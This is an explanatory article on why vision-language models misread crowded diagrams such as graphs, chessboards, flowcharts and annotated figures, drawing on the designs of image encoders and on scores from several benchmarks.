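# Why vision-language models fail on dense graphs, chessboards and annotated figures

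## How a vision-language model reads a diagram

A vision-language model is a language model (a program that writes text one small piece at a time) that also takes images as input. Claude, GPT and Gemini, the best-known models of 2026, are all examples. People use them to interpret photographs, charts, forms, circuit drawings, chess positions and labelled scientific figures. The models often read simple diagrams without error but make many more mistakes on crowded ones.

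A vision-language model can often list every connection in a drawing of ten numbered dots when nine lines join them into a tree, a network without loops, with the branches spread out below a root. It makes mistakes when thirty lines join the same ten dots. It might, for example, return 29 connections, of which only 27 are in the drawing, and leave out three real ones. Ten dots allow at most 24 straight lines without a crossing (3n − 6 for n dots), so with thirty lines at least six pairs must cross, and in most layouts far more do. A patient person could still check any of the thirty lines by tracing it with a finger.

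Drawings like these, which show a graph's nodes as dots or boxes and its edges as lines, are called node-link diagrams. The model could have lost the three missing edges at several points between processing the pixels and writing the list.

### From image to answer

Most current models have a vision encoder, a small connecting network, and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design for Qwen3-VL, a family of open models from Alibaba.

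The encoder first cuts the image into patches, which are small, fixed squares of pixels that do not overlap. An image of 512 by 512 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide has 32 patches along each side and 1,024 in all. Each patch contains 256 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 768 numbers per patch. If a chessboard exactly fills the image, each of its squares is 64 pixels wide and covers 4 × 4 = 16 patches.

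But if the board has a 20-pixel margin for its letters and numbers, the squares shrink to 59 pixels. Every border between squares except the middle one then runs through the inside of a row or column of patches, so a single patch holds the end of one square and the start of the next. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same image and patch size to test how well models copy out coloured grids. It sorts the cells into those well inside a patch, those that touch a patch border and those that a border splits, and this distinction matters to its results on what the encoder retains. In a graph, a horizontal edge 300 pixels long runs through about twenty patches, none of which shows both ends, so the model has to combine evidence from all along the line to tell which two nodes it joins.

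The encoder can do some of this combining itself. It turns each patch into a vector, then mixes information between the vectors over many layers, so each comes to reflect its surroundings as well as its own pixels. Extra numbers called positional embeddings mark where each patch sat, though Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories* that these preserve the two-dimensional arrangement only approximately. Training also affects what the vectors hold. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the encoder of the older Qwen2.5-VL is first trained with a CLIP-style objective, which rewards matching pictures to their captions, and only later trained with the rest of the model on questions about images. A caption such as "a network diagram" fits the thirty-line drawing whether or not node 3 connects to node 7, so the first stage does little to train the encoder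 to keep that information.

Most designs next merge neighbouring patches, because every vector that enters the language model adds computation. If the merger combines blocks of s by s patches, the number of visual tokens (the vectors that the language model receives) is the number of patches divided by s² (*Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report*, 2026). Qwen3-VL uses s = 2, so the 1,024 patches become 256 visual tokens, and each chess square goes from sixteen vectors to four. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes the same 2 × 2 step as "nearly free because adjacent patches are highly redundant". That is a reasonable assumption for sky or wallpaper, but it seems weaker for a diagram, where one patch may hold the tip of an arrow and the next may be blank.

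How much merging loses depends on how a model does it. Youtu-Parsing-Omni places the four vectors end to end, which keeps every number, and then compresses them with a small trained network. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, averages vectors over a larger area. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), its input is 896 by 896 pixels, cut into 4,096 patches, which average pooling reduces to 256 tokens, so each token is the average of sixteen vectors. Unless the encoder has included fine position in those vectors, the average doesn't show which of the sixteen patches contained a line. Qwen3-VL provides a second route for detail by taking vectors from three levels of the encoder, merging them separately and adding them to the first three layers of the language model.

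The connecting network also projects the merged vectors, converting them to the length that the language model uses for words. The vectors then join the words of the question in the model's input. The language model processes this input once, then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. If the model skips an empty square while copying out a chessboard row by row, it can therefore shift every later piece in that row by one place, even if it has recognised all the pieces.

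Companies with closed models publish less about the encoder, but their developer guides state how many tokens an image takes. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude Fable 5.2 uses one visual token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. OpenAI counts patches of 32 by 32 pixels for GPT-6 Astra. Users of Gemini 3 and 4 can choose a level from about 280 to 2,240 tokens per image, with 1,120 as the default, according to Google's *Media resolution*. The figures below are calculated for a chessboard that fills a 512 by 512 image (896 by 896 for Gemma 3).

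| Model | Tokens or patches for the image | Average per chess square |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 256 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 | 256 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 256 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 361 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 4, default level | about 1,120 | about 17.5 |

Four of the five models must identify a piece, its colour and its position from only about four to six vectors. These counts do not rank the models, since one vector can carry more information than another.

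Every model limits how much image detail it takes in, and these limits vary, so the same large engineering drawing can reach two models at very different levels of detail. Claude models from version 4.7 on shrink an image of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449, which reduces letters 12 pixels high to 8. At its "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra reduces a 2,048-pixel square to 1,600 pixels a side, while its default setting keeps the original size up to a much higher limit. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes dynamic resizing, where the token count follows the size of the image, from tiling, where the model cuts the image into larger blocks and processes those. Among open models, the token count rises substantially with image size in the Qwen family but changes little in the InternVL family.

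### What clutter consists of

Clutter here means many items that are close together, overlapping, crossing or alike, so that one is hard to pick out. These properties can occur separately. *Visual clutter* (Semizer, Gopu and Weiss, 2026), a study of how people and mathematical models judge clutter, distinguishes the number of items, their spatial organisation and the complexity of their surfaces. Diagrams need a slightly finer division.

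The simplest component is the number of items, such as nodes, edges, pieces or labels. Spacing is the distance between them. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) suggests that spacing might matter to a model in particular because objects close together may fall within one patch, which could lead the model to count too few. Overlap means that one item hides part of another. Graph-drawing research has a strict test for it, given in *Scalable Readability Evaluation for Graph Layouts* (2024): two nodes overlap if the distance between them is less than a set diameter.

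Line crossings occur mostly in node-link diagrams. *Identifying Cluttering Edges in Near-Planar Graphs* (2023) cites earlier work showing that people find shortest paths better in drawings with fewer crossings. The crossing angle also matters, and graph-drawing research usually treats about 70 degrees as ideal. Two lines that cross at 10 degrees stay within 16 pixels of each other, the width of one patch, for about 90 pixels on either side of the crossing, and a model could confuse them anywhere along that stretch.

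Similarity is how much the items look alike, such as a bishop and a pawn in a small typeface, or a dashed line and a dotted one. The counting study varies similarity separately from the number of items. The task is to count large magenta circles with small red stars as distractors, and the study makes the stars more like the circles one property at a time. Overlaid labels are text or arrows printed on top of the thing they describe. They hide part of it, and the reader must also work out which item each label belongs to.

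In most real diagrams, several components of density increase together. If ten nodes are placed on a circle and every pair is joined by a straight line, the drawing has 45 edges and 210 pairs of edges that cross, with less space between marks and around labels. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision Meets Graphs*, a survey of work on pictures of graphs, that a matrix view with one filled cell per edge removes the crossings but makes paths harder to trace. A full chessboard also has no crossings or overlap, but it has 64 fixed positions and up to 32 pieces, many of them alike. A model could well handle one kind of density and fail at another, so a finding about "dense" diagrams is hard to interpret without knowing which component the researchers changed.

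### Reading errors and computing errors

Suppose a model is asked for the shortest route from node 1 to node 10 in the thirty-line drawing and gets it wrong. It may have made a reading error, which means it misread what the diagram shows, for example by missing an edge. Or it may have read every edge correctly and then searched badly for the route. This is a computing error, a wrong answer worked out from a correctly read diagram.

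The final answer alone doesn't show whether a model misread a diagram or reasoned badly about it, so researchers also ask for a transcription, a written list of what the diagram contains. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) has models write out the structure of a drawing before they answer a counting question about it. Liu classes a wrong answer as a perceptual error if the transcription is also wrong, and as a computational error if the transcription is exact. Liu scores the transcription again for every question, since a model may read the same picture differently when the question changes. If a model misreads an edge and also searches badly, this method records only the perceptual error. As a cross-check, Liu also gives the model the correct edge list as text, so that it doesn't have to read the drawing.

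"Reading error" is itself a broad class. Between the pixels and the written answer, a failure could arise in any of these places:

- Encoding: the vectors that leave the encoder no longer distinguish a line that ends at node 4 from one that passes just beneath it.
- Passing the information on: the encoder's vectors hold the difference, but merging or projection loses it, or the language model fails to use it.
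- Binding, or keeping together the features of one object: the model finds the right labels and the right nodes and attaches label 7 to the node next door.
- Localisation, or saying where an item is: the model recognises a white knight and puts it on g3 when it stands on f3.
- Reliance on expectation: the model writes what such diagrams usually contain, for instance a queen on her home square that the picture shows to be empty.
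- Computing: the edge list is perfect and the route through it is not the shortest.

All but the last produce a wrong transcription, and it is seldom possible to tell from the transcription which one caused the error. A knight on the wrong square might come from blurred vectors, poor localisation or a mistake in copying out the row. Distinguishing these causes requires other kinds of experiment, using altered pictures or measurements inside the model. The developers' warnings describe only the symptom. OpenAI lists chess positions as an example of the precise localisation its models struggle with, and Anthropic says the positions that Claude reports are approximate.

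### How researchers score a reading, and how small errors compound

The strictest score is exact match, which counts a transcription or an answer only if every part is right. A chessboard with 63 of its 64 squares correct scores zero. Zhang and colleagues report both exact match and cell accuracy, the share of cells that are right. The same board scores 98.4% on cell accuracy. But cell accuracy can overstate how well a model reads a real board. In an endgame with six pieces left, a model that writes "empty" for every square gets 58 squares right, or 91%.

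Graphs have the same difficulty in a sharper form, because most pairs of nodes in a sparse graph have no edge between them. Edge F1 avoids it by ignoring the absent edges that a model rightly leaves out. It combines precision, the share of reported edges that are real, with recall, the share of real edges that the model reports:

F1 = 2 × correct edges / (reported edges + true edges)

For the thirty-line drawing above, with 27 correct edges among 29 reported, precision is 93%, recall is 90% and F1 is 54/59, or about 0.92. Exact match is zero. Whether 0.92 is good enough depends on the question. If the task is to find the shortest route, the three missing edges may lie far from it and not affect the answer, or one of them may be on it. The survey by Zhao and colleagues makes a similar point about longer problems, where a single missed endpoint can invalidate a whole chain of reasoning.

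Exact-match accuracy also falls as diagrams get larger, even if per-item accuracy stays the same. If a model reads each of n items correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it reads the whole diagram correctly with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per square, a model reads only about 53% of chessboards without a mistake (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). At 99.9% per square, it reads about 94% of boards correctly. To read 90% of boards correctly, a model can misread at most about one square in 600.

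A model may therefore go from nearly perfect on small diagrams to mostly wrong on large ones even if no single item is harder to read. At 99% accuracy per edge, it gets the nine-edge tree right 91% of the time and the thirty-edge graph 74%, without any effect from crowding. To show that clutter itself causes errors, a study has to show that p drops. The prediction also depends on what counts as an item. If the model must decide for every pair of nodes whether an edge joins them, both drawings require 45 decisions, so the formula predicts the same accuracy for both and any gap has to come from p.

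The formula's weak assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose 1% of squares are wrong on average, but errors always come eight at a time because the model loses track of position and gets a whole row wrong. Then only 8% of boards contain an error, and 92% are exactly right, compared with the 53% that the formula gives.

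## Benchmark scores on trees, graphs and boards

Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, Gutierrez, Angelikas and colleagues (2024) published one with 9,072 questions about pictures of trees and graphs like those in a data structures course. They wanted to know whether a student could get the answer by giving a model the picture. A script generated every drawing, so it is unlikely that the same problems were in the models' training data. Half the questions concern binary trees, in which each node has at most two branches below it, and half concern graphs. The drawings are small, with three to nine nodes in a 512-by-512-pixel image.

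GPT-4o had the best score on trees, 87.6%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the best score on graphs, 56.2%. For both scores, a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. The scores also come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure either model's gap between trees and graphs. The first-attempt scores are more informative.

| Model | Trees, first attempt | Graphs, first attempt | Trees, best of three | Graphs, best of three |
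|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.8% | 33.0% | 87.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4 Vision | 77.8% | 28.5% | 84.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 56.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.5% | 49.2% | 71.1% | 53.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 38.7% | 18.2% | 49.4% | 25.7% |

All eight models in the study scored higher on trees than on graphs, with gaps ranging from about 10 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 49 for GPT-4 Vision. The models also ranked differently on the two tasks, with GPT-4o ahead of Gemini 1.5 Flash on trees but behind it on graphs.

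Gutierrez and colleagues tested which features of a drawing mattered by fitting a logistic regression, a statistical model that uses a question's features to predict whether the answer will be right. The number of edges mattered most, and accuracy fell as it rose. Line thickness and node colour mattered much less. This is consistent with density causing the errors, but a nine-node drawing with more edges usually also has more crossings and a longer correct answer, and the paper's listed features do not include crossings.

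The tree questions require listing the nodes in one of three standard orders, called traversals, while the graph questions require listing every node's neighbours or the order in which a search from a given node would reach the others. One of the tree tasks has a shortcut. In a binary search tree, smaller numbers are always to the left of larger ones, so an "in-order" traversal lists the numbers in ascending order. One of the example responses in the paper starts from this rule, which lets a model sort the labels and ignore the edges. GPT-4o scored 82.3% on binary search trees and 73.3% on other binary trees at the first attempt. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute the better scores on search trees to their consistent structure, but sorting could explain part of the difference.

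A tree traversal has only one right answer, but a graph search can have several, because it can take a node's unvisited neighbours in any order. The paper describes a comparison with a ground-truth answer, which may have marked some valid searches as wrong.

*ReactBench* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split on diagrams of chemical reactions. Models handled simple linear diagrams well, but their performance dropped sharply on diagrams with branching paths, converging flows or cycles, even when they only had to count endpoints. Counting endpoints takes little computation, so this result is harder to attribute to difficult questions than the graph-search result is.

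### Boards

Board games avoid some of these complications because a board has no lines to trace and each position has exactly one correct transcription. Wang, Zhuang and Wu (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Good Game Players?*, gave eight models screenshots of randomly generated positions from six games and asked for the contents of every square as a grid of symbols. The score is the share of squares transcribed correctly. The table shows the scores of the three commercial models on five of the games and the score from random guessing.

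| Game | Squares | Possible contents of a square | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 3 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.709 | 0.332 |
| Reversi | 64 | 3 | 0.992 | 0.882 | 0.195 | 0.333 |
| Sudoku | 81 | 10 | 0.912 | 0.723 | 0.122 | 0.103 |
| Gomoku | 225 | 3 | 0.742 | 0.583 | 0.013 | 0.332 |
| Chess | 64 | 13 | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.271 | 0.079 |

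The best models read tic-tac-toe boards almost perfectly, but the best score on chess is barely over half. The larger board doesn't seem to be the main reason, at least for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It read the 64 squares of Reversi slightly more accurately than the nine squares of tic-tac-toe, then did far worse on the 64 squares of chess. Reversi uses plain black and white discs, while chess has twelve kinds of piece, several of which look alike, and the model has to choose among thirteen symbols when it writes its answer. The similarity between the pieces, or the larger set of symbols, seems to have mattered more than the number of squares.

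Claude's score fell to 0.742 on Gomoku, which also has only black and white stones but uses a board of 225 squares. Part of that drop comes from errors in writing out the board. Wang and colleagues report that models often returned a grid of the wrong size, such as 15 by 16, or got stuck repeating themselves. The score does not distinguish a model that identifies every stone but adds a column from one that mistakes a black stone for a white one.

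Some of the low scores probably don't measure how well the models read images. GPT-4o scored below random guessing on Reversi and Gomoku, and Wang and colleagues note that it often responded that it couldn't parse the image. On chess, GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL and Phi-3 all scored exactly 0.271, which would be unlikely if their answers depended on the pieces shown. They may have output nearly the same board, perhaps an empty one, for every image.

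*Seeing Without Understanding*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that models that misread a board tend to shift neighbouring pieces together in the same direction. These localisation errors violate the assumption behind the formula pⁿ that errors are independent. At Claude's accuracy of 0.992 per square on Reversi, the formula predicts a perfect transcription of about 60% of boards, but the share would be higher if errors occurred in blocks.

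Scores for playing a game are even less informative about how well a model reads the board. Wang and colleagues also asked the models for a legal move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which transcribed Reversi boards almost perfectly, found a legal move only 25.5% of the time, against 12.7% for random choice. On chess, it had the best transcriptions but made legal moves in 13.3% of cases, while GPT-4o, with a transcription score half as high, made them in 50.9%. A model may have learned which chess moves are common and often legal, and so do reasonably well without seeing the board clearly.

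*Seeing Without Understanding* reports the same kind of failure, with models misapplying the rules even when they had read the board perfectly. They were much better at checking whether a completed move was legal than at predicting whether a future move was possible. More powerful models and step-by-step instructions did not fix the problems.

*Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) showed 14 models pictures of finished positions from four strategy games and asked about each position once under the standard rules and once under inverse rules. Accuracy was higher under the standard rules. Because the board is identical in both cases, the loss comes from applying an unfamiliar rule rather than from misreading a crowded image.

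### Graph scores from newer models

The models in those two early studies date from 2024 or earlier. *DiGraphHal-Bench* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, on directed graphs, in which every edge is an arrow. The graphs, drawn by the common layout programs Graphviz and Mermaid, resemble flowcharts, with text in the nodes and on some of the arrows.

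In one task, the model transcribes the whole graph. In a second, it picks out edges with a particular layout: long edges, which span at least a third of the image's height or width; reverse edges, which run against the chart's main direction; and pairs of edges that cross. All scores below are F1 scores.

| Model | All nodes | All edges | Long edges | Reverse edges | Crossing pairs, strict | Crossing pairs, partial |
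|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

The scores in the first two columns are much higher than any of the 2024 graph results, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. GPT-5 and competing models recover nearly all the edges of an ordinary flowchart. Every model in the table still scores higher on nodes than on edges.

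The other columns don't prove that crossings cause misreadings. Gemini 2.5 falls from 0.97 on all edges to 0.28 on crossing pairs, but the two tasks are different. A model can transcribe an edge by finding the nodes at its ends, while listing the crossing pairs also requires judging where lines meet. It could therefore transcribe both lines correctly and still miss that they cross. Gemini's partial score, which gives credit for some of the edges involved, is much higher, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the models fail at relating the two edges as well as at seeing them. A fairer test would compare how accurately models transcribe edges that cross and edges that don't.

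The benchmark also has few crossing lines, because layout programs try to keep lines apart. The test set has 347 questions about long edges in the Graphviz drawings and only 39 about crossings; for Mermaid the numbers are 409 and 121. The high scores for whole graphs therefore come mostly from tidy drawings and may not hold for the thirty-line graph on ten nodes.

Smaller pictures weren't always easier. Fan and colleagues also cropped the full charts, cutting off nodes and arrows at the border, and told the models to report only what was fully visible. Claude 4.5's edge F1 dropped from 0.94 on full charts to 0.79 on the crops, and GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.75. Precision fell more than recall, so the models mainly erred by adding edges that should not have been there. GPT-5 lost only about a point. The number of items can't explain these errors, because a crop contains fewer items than the full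 chart.

A model can also transcribe a diagram well but locate its parts poorly. GPT-5 found nearly every node, but only 13% of the boxes it drew around given nodes were accurate. A box counted as accurate if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. Poor localisation matters little on a flowchart, because an edge list needs no coordinates, but a chess transcription depends on the position of every piece. This may be one reason why models can do well on flowcharts and badly on chessboards.

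*MVGraph* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder transcription task. Each problem shows two to eight pictures of related graphs, and the model must list the nodes and edges of each picture separately. A single picture has 7 to 20 nodes, with neutral names such as E13, and most edges carry a label such as R2. Zhu and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 and 2026, including Qwen3.8-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Gemma 4, and none exceeded 47% exact match.

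Exact match makes the models look worse than they are, because one misread edge fails the whole problem. An average problem contains about 27 different edges. A model that read each edge correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all the edges right on only about 44% of problems, before counting any node errors. Every model had a higher node F1 than edge F1, and the F1 scores were well above exact match, so the models generally recovered part of the structure but not all of it.

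Other tasks in MVGraph make the difference between nodes and edges more concrete:

| Task | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the different nodes across all pictures | 98.0% | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Count the different edges across all pictures | 73.0% | 67.0% | 26.5% |
| List the nodes found in one picture only | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.5% |
| List the edges found in one picture only | 54.0% | 57.5% | 28.0% |

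Part of this gap arises because a model must get both end nodes and the label right for each edge, which gives it three chances to make a mistake, compared with one for a node. That would make edges about three times as error-prone, which probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The counting problems average about 33 nodes and 40 edges. If errors are independent and never cancel out, GLM-5.3-Flash's scores in the first two rows correspond to an error on about one node in 1,600 and one edge in 125, making edges more than ten times as error-prone. This estimate is rough because the model must also recognise when the same edge appears in two pictures, but it suggests that working out which nodes a line joins is a good deal harder than reading the nodes' names.

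Neither benchmark covers the strongest models of late 2026. DiGraphHal-Bench tests no models newer than GPT-5's generation, and MVGraph includes no GPT, Gemini or Claude models, so their scores don't establish a limit on what Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra can read.

### Why the scores cannot isolate clutter

Across these studies, models fairly consistently do worse on graphs than on trees, worse on edges than on nodes, and worse on chess than on tic-tac-toe. It is unclear whether clutter is the cause, because dense diagrams differ from simple ones in many other ways.

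Take a tree and a complete graph, both with ten nodes. The tree has nine edges, and a careful person can always draw it without a crossing. The complete graph, which joins every pair of nodes, has 45 edges. Its 210 crossings on a circle arise because any four nodes form a four-sided figure whose two diagonals cross, so there is one crossing for each way to choose four nodes from ten:

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 210

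On average, each line crosses about nine others. Rearranging the nodes can reduce the number of crossings, but with straight lines at least 62 remain. Nine lines leave each node on the circle, spaced 18 degrees apart, so neighbouring lines stay within one patch width of each other for about the first 50 pixels. The two drawings therefore differ in the number of items, the crossings and the spacing, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these.

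The required answer also gets longer. A model with 99% accuracy per edge would transcribe the nine-edge tree perfectly 91% of the time but the complete graph only 64% of the time, even if clutter had no effect. Longer answers, like the Gomoku grids, also give a model more opportunities to lose its place or repeat itself.

A denser graph is not necessarily harder to transcribe. Only one complete graph exists on ten labelled nodes, so a model that recognises the figure can list all 45 pairs without tracing a single line. The same ten nodes allow 100 million different trees and more than four trillion graphs with 22 edges. The hardest graph to transcribe is probably one with many edges present and many missing, because its overall shape reveals little about which edges are there. A benchmark that reports accuracy by number of edges could therefore show accuracy recovering at the highest edge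 counts, even if the model is no better at tracing lines there.

Graphs also require more computation than trees. Exactly one route joins any two nodes in a tree, while a complete graph on ten nodes has 109,601 routes between any two nodes that visit no node twice. If the edges have different lengths, the shortest route is no longer obvious from the picture, and a model that has read every edge correctly can still pick the wrong one. The model must also remember which nodes it has visited when it searches a graph, because a loop can lead it back to them.

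DiGraphHal-Bench gives an idea of how much the question alone can affect accuracy. In one task, the model receives part of a path through a flowchart and must fill in the missing steps. GPT-5 answered 92% of these questions correctly when the path had no loop, and 59% when it had to contain one. Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 94% to 74%. The loop questions can only come from charts with loops, which may be somewhat more tangled, but following a loop once and then leaving it is also a harder instruction to carry out.

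The main tasks in MVGraph are standard graph theory problems, with the necessary edges spread over two to four pictures. On the same pictures, Qwen3.8-Flash averaged 2.6% when it answered directly and 50.4% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Extra reasoning may help a model use more of the detail it has, for instance by listing the edges before it searches for a route, but it can't add detail to the image.

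As a check, Zhu and colleagues also gave the models the graphs as text, already merged into one. One task was topological sorting, which asks for an order of the nodes in which every arrow points forward. DeepSeek-Flash scored 0% from the pictures and 100% from the text, so it could do the computing and must have failed at reading the pictures or merging them. GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 0% from both, so even a perfect reading of the diagrams would not have been enough for it to solve these problems.

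## Benchmark scores on annotated figures and engineering drawings

Scripts generated most of the trees, graphs and boards in the previous benchmarks, so the correct answers were already known. People draw the figures in research papers and repair manuals, bending arrows around boxes and putting labels wherever there is room to fit everything on a page. Scores on these figures better reflect performance in everyday use, but the correct answers are harder to establish.

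### Labels and arrows in research figures

*SciFigBench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 4,352 method figures from AI conference papers. A method figure shows how a system works, using modules (labelled boxes or symbols) joined by arrows. The papers don't list the connections in each figure, so Wu and colleagues compiled them.

A character-recognition program located each text label, and a vision-language model then read a close-up and chose the more reliable reading. A segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to each object, outlined the modules and arrows. Software thinned each arrow to a single line to find its two ends, a vision-language model predicted which end was the head, and the software attached each end to the nearest module. Twenty trained annotators then checked everything and corrected the errors. The table compares the automatic draft with the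 corrected version.

| Annotation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text labels | 95.46% | 95.72% | 95.59% |
| Module boxes | 57.01% | 71.80% | 63.56% |
| Arrow ends | 67.78% | 87.07% | 76.23% |
| Overall | 76.96% | 88.23% | 82.21% |

The overall F1 of 82.21% is for the draft, before annotators corrected it. The models were scored against the corrected answers, which should be considerably better. Even this purpose-built software read text far more accurately than it found modules or arrows, and it attached only about 71% of the arrow ends it located to the right module.

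The benchmark has 40,670 questions of five kinds. In the text task, coloured boxes mark one to six labels and the model copies them out in order. Three tasks involve only arrows: whether an arrow runs directly from one marked module to another, how many arrows enter or leave a module, and whether any route along the arrows leads from one module to another. In the last task, the model is given a module's name and must list the labels of its direct neighbours, which requires both reading text and following arrows.

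| Model | Text | Direct arrow | Route | Arrow count | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8 | 55.8 | 51.8 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71.2 | 67.3 | 54.1 | 55.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.7 | 66.0 | 55.3 | 42.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 70.9 | 59.2 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 43.6 |
| Random guessing | – | 50.0 | 50.0 | – | – |

The columns use different scales. The text score gives partial credit for small spelling errors, while random guessing would score 50% on the direct-arrow and route questions. If each model guesses whenever it can't determine the answer, GPT-5.5's direct-arrow score of 55.8% means it can determine about 12% of the answers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 67.3% means it can determine about 35%. The gap between text and arrows is therefore wider than the difference in raw scores.

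Some models also favour one answer and cannot reliably tell whether an arrow or route exists. Qwen3.5-VL-27B correctly rejected 96% of the pairs with no direct arrow but confirmed only 22% of the real arrows. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite bias on the route questions, answering 80% correctly when a route existed and 22% when none did.

Larger models were better mainly at reading text. From the smallest Qwen3.5-VL model (2 billion parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the text score rose from 19.8 to 70.9, the direct-arrow score rose from 46.2 to 59.2, and the route score rose by one point.

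Wu and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, which could have lowered the route scores in particular. This is less likely to explain the direct-arrow scores, since that question needs no search. For comparison, they ran an ordinary graph program on the uncorrected automatic draft. The program scored 65.2% on routes despite the draft's many mistakes, while Qwen3.5-VL-27B scored 50.2%. These results suggest that the models make more errors in reading the graph than in computing the answer, at least when they answer without much reasoning. The benchmark does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so it's unclear how far the weakness persists in the strongest models.

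### Connections in flowcharts and piping diagrams

*FlowExtract* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) repeats a widespread claim that vision-language models handle text and nodes reasonably well but have edge F1 scores below 0.30 on a dataset of 13,858 flowcharts. The result comes from *FlowLearn* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tested the leading models of April 2024, using 100 samples per task for the most expensive ones. The dataset includes 3,858 flowcharts from scientific papers, but the edge scores come only from simulated charts with three to ten nodes.

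Claude 3 Opus had the best scores, with a node F1 of 0.94 and an edge F1 of 0.30. GPT-4V scored 0.72 and 0.22. Misread labels explain little of the gap between Claude's node and edge scores. An edge counts as correct only if the labels at both ends are right, but a model that read each label correctly 94% of the time would still get both right about 88% of the time. The labels were random English words, so the model could not use their meanings to guess which nodes were connected.

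These charts were small, so the result is evidence of trouble with arrows rather than density. It is also out of date, because GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 later reached an edge F1 of 0.94 on DiGraphHal-Bench. Pan and colleagues drew their charts with Mermaid, one of the two layout programs used for that benchmark.

Gil de Avalle and colleagues also ran their own comparison on seven troubleshooting charts from a factory. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model from 2024, had a node F1 of 0.34 and an edge F1 of 0.11. Their program, which does not use a vision-language model, detects arrowheads and traces each line back to its source. It scored 0.99 on nodes but only 0.67 on edges, mainly because it missed arrowheads that were small or partly covered by other lines. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the drawings and affects other kinds of software too.

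Piping and instrumentation diagrams are much larger. They show an industrial plant's tanks, pumps, valves and sensors, each labeled with a short code called a tag, and the pipes and signal lines between them. In *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs*, Zhu, Duong and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Pro on two of these drawings, one with 38 tagged items and 53 connections and the other with 73 and 101. They cut each drawing into eight slices and ran every method ten times.

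In the one-step method, the model receives the slices and lists all the tags and connections together. In the two-step method, it first lists only the tags. A second copy of the model works out the connections from that list, without seeing the drawing. Some versions also supply an overview of the process or a document of general design rules, such as which units normally connect. The table shows the average percentage of true items and connections that each method recovered.

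| Method | Small drawing, tags | Small drawing, connections | Large drawing, tags | Large drawing, connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 86.3 | 55.6 | 78.4 | 58.9 |
| One step, with overview | 87.4 | 60.0 | 78.2 | 66.6 |
| Two steps | 100.0 | 50.2 | 100.0 | 37.8 |
| Two steps, with overview and design rules | 100.0 | 80.6 | 99.7 | 74.1 |

With the task split, the model got every tag right, which suggests that it could already read them but lost some when it also had to write out the connections. Splitting the task alone made the connections less accurate. They improved only when the second copy received the design rules.

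Zhu, Duong and colleagues conclude that separating extraction from reasoning helps when domain knowledge guides it. But the best method recovers about three-quarters or more of the connections without looking at the pipes, by inferring what a plant with those tags would normally contain. It does better than the model that looks at the lines. That may be useful for a conventional plant, but it could miss an unusual bypass that an engineer most needs to know about. On the large drawing, the best method missed about 26 connections and made roughly 22 further errors, such as adding connections that weren't there. The test used only two drawings, so the percentages could be quite different on others.

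In all these studies, models read labels better than the lines that join them, as they did in MVGraph. The gap varies a lot with the model and the task.

### Callouts and leader lines

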